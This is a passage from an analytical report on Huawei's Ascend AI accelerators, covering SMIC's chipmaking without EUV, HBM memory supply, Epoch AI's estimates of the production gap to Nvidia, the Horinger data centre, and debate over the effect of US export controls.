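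Huawei designs its own chips, but American makers of chip design software have needed a licence to supply it since 2019. In 2023 Huawei said that it and its Chinese partners had developed tools for 14-nanometre chips and older generations. Those tools do not cover the Ascend line, so Huawei may still depend on old copies of American programs.

### How SMIC makes chips without EUV

SMIC prints its chips with ASML's DUV machines. For patterns finer than about 43 nanometres, it has to expose a layer several times, a technique called multiple patterning.

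In the simplest version, the fab prints every second line of a pattern, etches those lines into the wafer, adds a new light-sensitive coating and prints the lines in between. The second exposure must line up with the first to within a few nanometres, or neighbouring lines will touch. The fab can avoid this alignment problem by printing widely spaced ridges, coating their sides with a thin film and removing the ridges, which leaves two thin walls in place of each. Doing this once brings the features down to about 22 nanometres, and doing it twice to about 11, slightly finer than a standard EUV machine can print in one exposure. But the method produces only parallel lines, so the fab needs further exposures to cut them into a circuit.

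The losses from the extra passes add up. Suppose an EUV machine could print ten layers of a chip in one pass each, while SMIC needs four passes for each layer. That makes 30 extra passes. If each of them ruins 1% of the chips,

0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%

of the chips that would otherwise have worked survive. In 2025, Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cited reported yields of under 50% for SMIC's 7-nanometre process, against 90% for TSMC's.

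Huawei has adapted its designs to this by making the dies smaller. Its previous accelerator, the Ascend 910C, has two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI's example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70% yield implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, the yield formula given earlier gives a yield of 18% for the larger Ascend dies and 35% for the smaller ones, so each wafer of smaller dies would supply about twice as much working silicon.

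Even at such yields, SMIC probably has enough capacity. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected it to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. A wafer has room for about 140 of the 950's dies. If 35% work, that is enough for about 25 accelerators, and 1.5 million accelerators would take

1,500,000 ÷ 25 = 60,000 wafers a year,

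or 5,000 a month, only 8% of SMIC's advanced capacity. Phone processors and other companies' AI chips compete for the rest.

SMIC still relies on foreign machines, above all ASML's, and on parts to keep them running. Huawei is trying to replace these machines through SiCarrier, a toolmaker that copies foreign equipment, but Huawei is also a big customer of the companies SiCarrier copies. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei and its affiliates spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making them the world's fourth-largest buyer.

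Huawei also got finished dies from TSMC after the cut-off. Its intermediaries, including the Chinese company Sophgo, ordered more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC while hiding who they were for. Many of the accelerators Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025 therefore contained processors made in Taiwan. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected this stock to run out within nine months.

### Memory from CXMT and from stockpiles

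HBM is much scarcer in China than processor dies. The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Between those dates, Samsung sent about 7 million stacks to China. Patel and colleagues estimate that China bought 13 million stacks in total from all suppliers. Each 910C needs eight, so that was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

China's main memory maker, CXMT, is one of the world's larger producers of ordinary DRAM but has only begun to make HBM. In late November, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei announced its own HBM in 2025 (TrendForce, *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026*, 2025) but has not said who manufactures it.

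For 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators, worth about 880,000 H100-equivalents. It worked out which memory each type would probably use. The last column here multiplies the units by each chip's rating, about 0.76 for the 910C and 0.5 for the 950:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Probable source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, not HBM, probably from CXMT | 380,000 |
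| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled in 2024 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 40,000 |

About a third of the accelerators use foreign memory, but they provide over 40% of the total computing capacity. The smuggling estimate is the least certain, because Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue. The figure for Chinese HBM could be too high if Downing is right about CXMT.

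The 950PR seems to have rescued Huawei's production in 2026. A year earlier, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make even a million accelerators in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference where slow memory does the least harm, and half of Huawei's 2026 output now uses no HBM.

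If all foreign memory disappeared, Huawei could still make around 500,000 H100-equivalents a year, the total of the other two rows of the table. By comparison, the bloc in the earlier example, which had Europe's share, would get no new chips after a cut-off. But a year of Huawei's output would equal only about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and Huawei could sustain that output only while the foreign machines in Chinese fabs kept running.

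### Software, clusters and electricity

CANN is Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, the software Nvidia's customers use to program its chips. Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA, while *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) calls Huawei's software ecosystem "already mature". Both assessments could be fair, because the paper looks mainly at work by the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, whose engineers are unusually good at programming chips directly. Less skilled labs may still struggle with the same software. DeepSeek has since published many of its tools for Huawei's Ascend chips, which should help those labs. Little of this software could be cut off from abroad, since its foreign components are mostly open source.

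Huawei makes up for weak accelerators by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 GPUs, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks. Huawei said in September 2026 that more than 1,000 systems built from 910Cs were in use, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has 384 chips, they add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. A larger system, due at the end of 2026, will join 8,192 Ascend 950s for a total of about 4,100 H100-equivalents, roughly the same as 23 of Nvidia's Blackwell racks.

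In Nvidia's rack, all the GPUs can send data to each other at full speed at the same time. Huawei's 8,192-chip system can't do this. It has eight pods of 16 racks, with 64 chips in each rack, and distant chips communicate over links shared with many others. The software therefore has to assign work so that chips exchanging a lot of data are close together. This suits some models better than others, and Huawei has not published measurements of how well it works. SemiAnalysis also believed in 2025 that TSMC was still making the switch chips for these systems, again through shell companies.

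Large systems of weak chips use a lot of electricity, but China has plenty. It added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 alone, though much of that was solar and wind, which do not generate power all the time. Yew and Wen say this expansion could help narrow the gap with the US (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, 2026). For now, it mostly lets China tolerate inefficient chips, because more electricity cannot make up for a shortage of memory.

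### How Epoch AI estimates the gap to Nvidia

The Epoch AI study treats memory as the limit on production. It starts from estimates of how many wafers CXMT, XMC and the foreign manufacturers devote to HBM, and assigns Huawei and Nvidia a share. It then deducts manufacturing losses to get the usable memory for each company. Dividing this by the memory in each accelerator gives the number of accelerators, and multiplying that by their speed gives total computing capacity.

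This makes it possible to split Nvidia's lead into two parts, how much usable HBM it has and how much computing capacity it gets from each gigabyte:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's lead in computing capacity per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total | 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200 times | 11 × 9 ≈ 100 times |

The totals count only Ascend chips with Chinese HBM. Nvidia's 2026 output, around 23 million H100-equivalents, is about 25 times that of all Ascend chips, including those with memory from other sources.

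Memory is therefore the main problem now, but by 2028 the weakness of the chips will matter almost as much. Huawei's output using Chinese HBM grows about eightfold in two years, to nearly a million H100-equivalents, while Nvidia's grows about fourfold, to nearly 100 million. Nvidia's lead shrinks as a ratio but more than quadruples in absolute terms.

Some of these figures are sensitive to the assumptions. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches each year's forecast wafer rate only at the end of that year, and that it takes five months to get from wafer to finished accelerator. Together these assumptions cut Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. The ninefold lead in 2028 depends partly on how much memory Nvidia puts in its Rubin Ultra chip. The study assumes 256 gigabytes because of the worldwide shortage, but early reports said 1 terabyte. At 1 terabyte,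 Nvidia could make only about a quarter as many chips from the same memory supply, which would reduce its total lead from 100 times to roughly 25. Huawei also looks stronger when the comparison is by memory speed, which matters a lot for inference and puts Nvidia's 2028 lead at 32 times.

Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Its memory supply would grow elevenfold and match Nvidia's, but Nvidia would still have nine times as much computing capacity per gigabyte. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

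Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could be making 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year by 2030. That would be under a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but roughly as many as the world had at the end of 2025, and more than enough for any government's essential services.

### Stacking logic to make up for old processes

SMIC will probably not get much beyond a 5-nanometre-class process before 2030, unless China's EUV prototype becomes a production machine sooner than expected. Huawei's answer is to stack two or more layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The transistors stay the same size, but more of them fit above each square millimetre, and some signals travel a shorter distance. Huawei wants to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031.

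Huawei has started with phone chips. It reports that its first folded one, from 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor. Accelerators are much harder to stack because they are larger and hotter. At the defect rate used above, 70% of phone dies work, so 49% of two-die stacks would work. Only 12% of 800-square-millimetre accelerator dies work, so fewer than 2% of their stacks would. Huawei could avoid much of this loss by testing the dies before joining them, but it would still have to cool the lower layer and supply both layers with power.

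Huawei's first folded Ascend chip is due in 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack logic in 2028, using a 1.6-nanometre-class process, so the technique itself would not give Huawei an advantage. Stacking suits China because few export controls apply to the machines that join dies. However, some of the leading machines come from Austria and the Netherlands, so stacking could replace one dependence on European toolmakers with another.

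### The Horinger data centre

One of China's largest AI data centres is in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for computing. Huawei owns the chips, which are probably 910Bs and 910Cs. Epoch AI followed construction on satellite images and judged that a building was running when the images showed its cooling-tower fans turning. It estimated the computing capacity from the cooling equipment and the types of chip available, so that figure is less certain than the existence of the buildings.

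*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts this at about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Colossus 2 would therefore have nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's entire production in 2026.

On paper, Horinger could complete the large training run calculated earlier in

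145,000 ÷ 81,000 × 100 days ≈ 180 days.

In practice the run would take longer, around 230 days, because a 910C is rated at about 76% of an H100's speed but reached only 60% in tests by DeepSeek. That is slow for a leading lab, but a single Chinese site could still train a model that would have been very large by the standards of 2025.

Horinger needs 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, about 70% more than the Nvidia hardware that Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN ordered. Another building, planned for early 2028 with Ascend 950DTs, would need about 3.6 kilowatts. The newer chips look less efficient partly because this measure uses 8-bit arithmetic, and the 950DT is twice as fast in 4-bit.

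### Which Chinese models run on Chinese chips

Chinese labs are much further along in serving models on domestic chips than in training them there.

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the system already handles substantial customer traffic. Over two hours, requests averaged 98,000 tokens of input. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each user then received about 138 tokens a second. These are DeepSeek's own figures, and caching helped because the chips had already processed most of the input.

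A user would be happy with such speeds, but a data centre operator also needs to know how many users each chip can serve. 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), a Chinese market report, gives the 950DT's throughput as 33% of an unnamed competing platform's for reading prompts and 42% for generating answers. To serve the same number of users, DeepSeek would need about three Ascend chips for each of the competitor's to read prompts, and 2.4 to generate answers. That is expensive but workable for a country with enough electricity, if it can get the chips.

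Chinese chips have a more mixed record in training. Blablová and Rahman found that developers used Western hardware to train over 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024. The first large language model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware was iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, in January 2024. Huawei has trained its own models on Ascend chips, but by mid-2025 it had disclosed only runs with several thousand chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

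The most ambitious claim comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops AI. It says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* sets out to check. The number of chips is no obstacle. Training takes about six operations per active parameter and token, so a model that uses 40 billion of its parameters at a time and learns from 30 trillion tokens needs

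6 × 4×10¹⁰ × 3×10¹³ ≈ 7×10²⁴ operations.

If the accelerators were as fast as 910Cs and achieved 20% of their rated speed, 50,000 of them would need about 11 days. Keeping that many chips working together without a fault is harder, and DeepSeek's failure with R2 shows how serious the problem can be. Tech Buzz China also examines whether DeepSeek trained its V4 model, released as a preview in April 2026, on Huawei chips.

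Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot still seem to train their best models on Nvidia chips, many of them abroad. Serving models on Ascend frees these labs' Nvidia chips for training.

### Whether China is falling behind or catching up

In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), McGuire argues that export controls are working and that Huawei is falling further behind. He calculates that the best American chips were five times as powerful as Huawei's best in 2025 and would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. Even with production figures he considers very generous to Huawei, including 2 million accelerators in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. He rates China as equal or superior in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, which would make hardware its only serious bottleneck.

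Epoch AI's later estimates broadly support McGuire. It estimates 1.5 million accelerators for 2026, halfway between his central and generous cases, and puts Huawei's output below 4% of Nvidia's.

Others believe China has accepted less capacity for now in exchange for independence and will close the gap. Their strongest evidence is SMIC's spare capacity. Patel and colleagues calculated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, so progress at CXMT could raise production quickly. But they concluded from the same calculation that the controls had been effective and that Washington should tighten them. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027.

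Huawei's Ascend 960DT, originally due at the end of 2027, should now be ready in the first quarter, according to Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*. The 960PR will have twice the 4-bit speed Huawei previously announced, according to the headline of Shilov (2026), *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. Ma's article, in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes an industry expert who calls China's momentum "unstoppable" and an economist who admits that advanced manufacturing still lags. Huawei conceded at the same event that supply could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

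Better chips would reduce Nvidia's lead in computing capacity per gigabyte of memory but would not provide more memory. If the new designs doubled the capacity Huawei gets from each gigabyte in 2028, its total gap with Nvidia using Chinese HBM would fall from about 100 times to about 50. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), published a week after Huawei's announcement, still put the gap for 2026 at roughly 25 times.

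Market shares can overstate China's progress. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports forecasts that Chinese suppliers will have 56% of the country's AI server market in 2026 and chips designed by its internet companies another 23%, while foreign suppliers fall from 34% to 21%. But American controls and Beijing's own limits on Nvidia purchases both keep foreign chips out, so Chinese companies could gain share even if they could not meet demand. The figures also leave out the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad.

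The pessimistic view is more convincing on China's share of world compute, at least until 2028. But the optimistic view has a good point about independence, since Huawei can already supply enough chips to serve large numbers of users. A government that mainly fears losing access may care more about having that supply than about matching Nvidia.

### Evidence that would decide between them

The first good test of the optimistic view will come in 2027, when Huawei should have used up its stockpile of foreign HBM. In 2026 it needed HBM for about 750,000 accelerators, and Chinese factories supplied enough for 240,000. For Huawei to make as many in 2027 without foreign memory, Chinese HBM production would have to triple, or grow even more if each new chip carries more memory. Independent engineers could take apart a few 950DTs to see who made the memory. If most of it came from CXMT, and Huawei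 was still shipping more accelerators than in 2026, the optimistic view would look much stronger.

A frontier model trained from start to finish on Chinese chips would be equally informative, provided the lab disclosed how many chips it used, how long the run took and how often the run failed. Labs' purchases are also useful evidence. If labs kept choosing Ascend for training when they could legally buy Nvidia's H200, Huawei's hardware and software would have to be better than Epoch AI thinks.

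None of this would show whether China could do without foreign machines. If ASML and its Japanese competitors had to stop servicing Chinese fabs, as the MATCH Act proposes, SMIC's production over the following year or two would show how much of the supply chain China controls. A sharp fall would mean even China's domestic accelerators depended on foreign engineers and spare parts.
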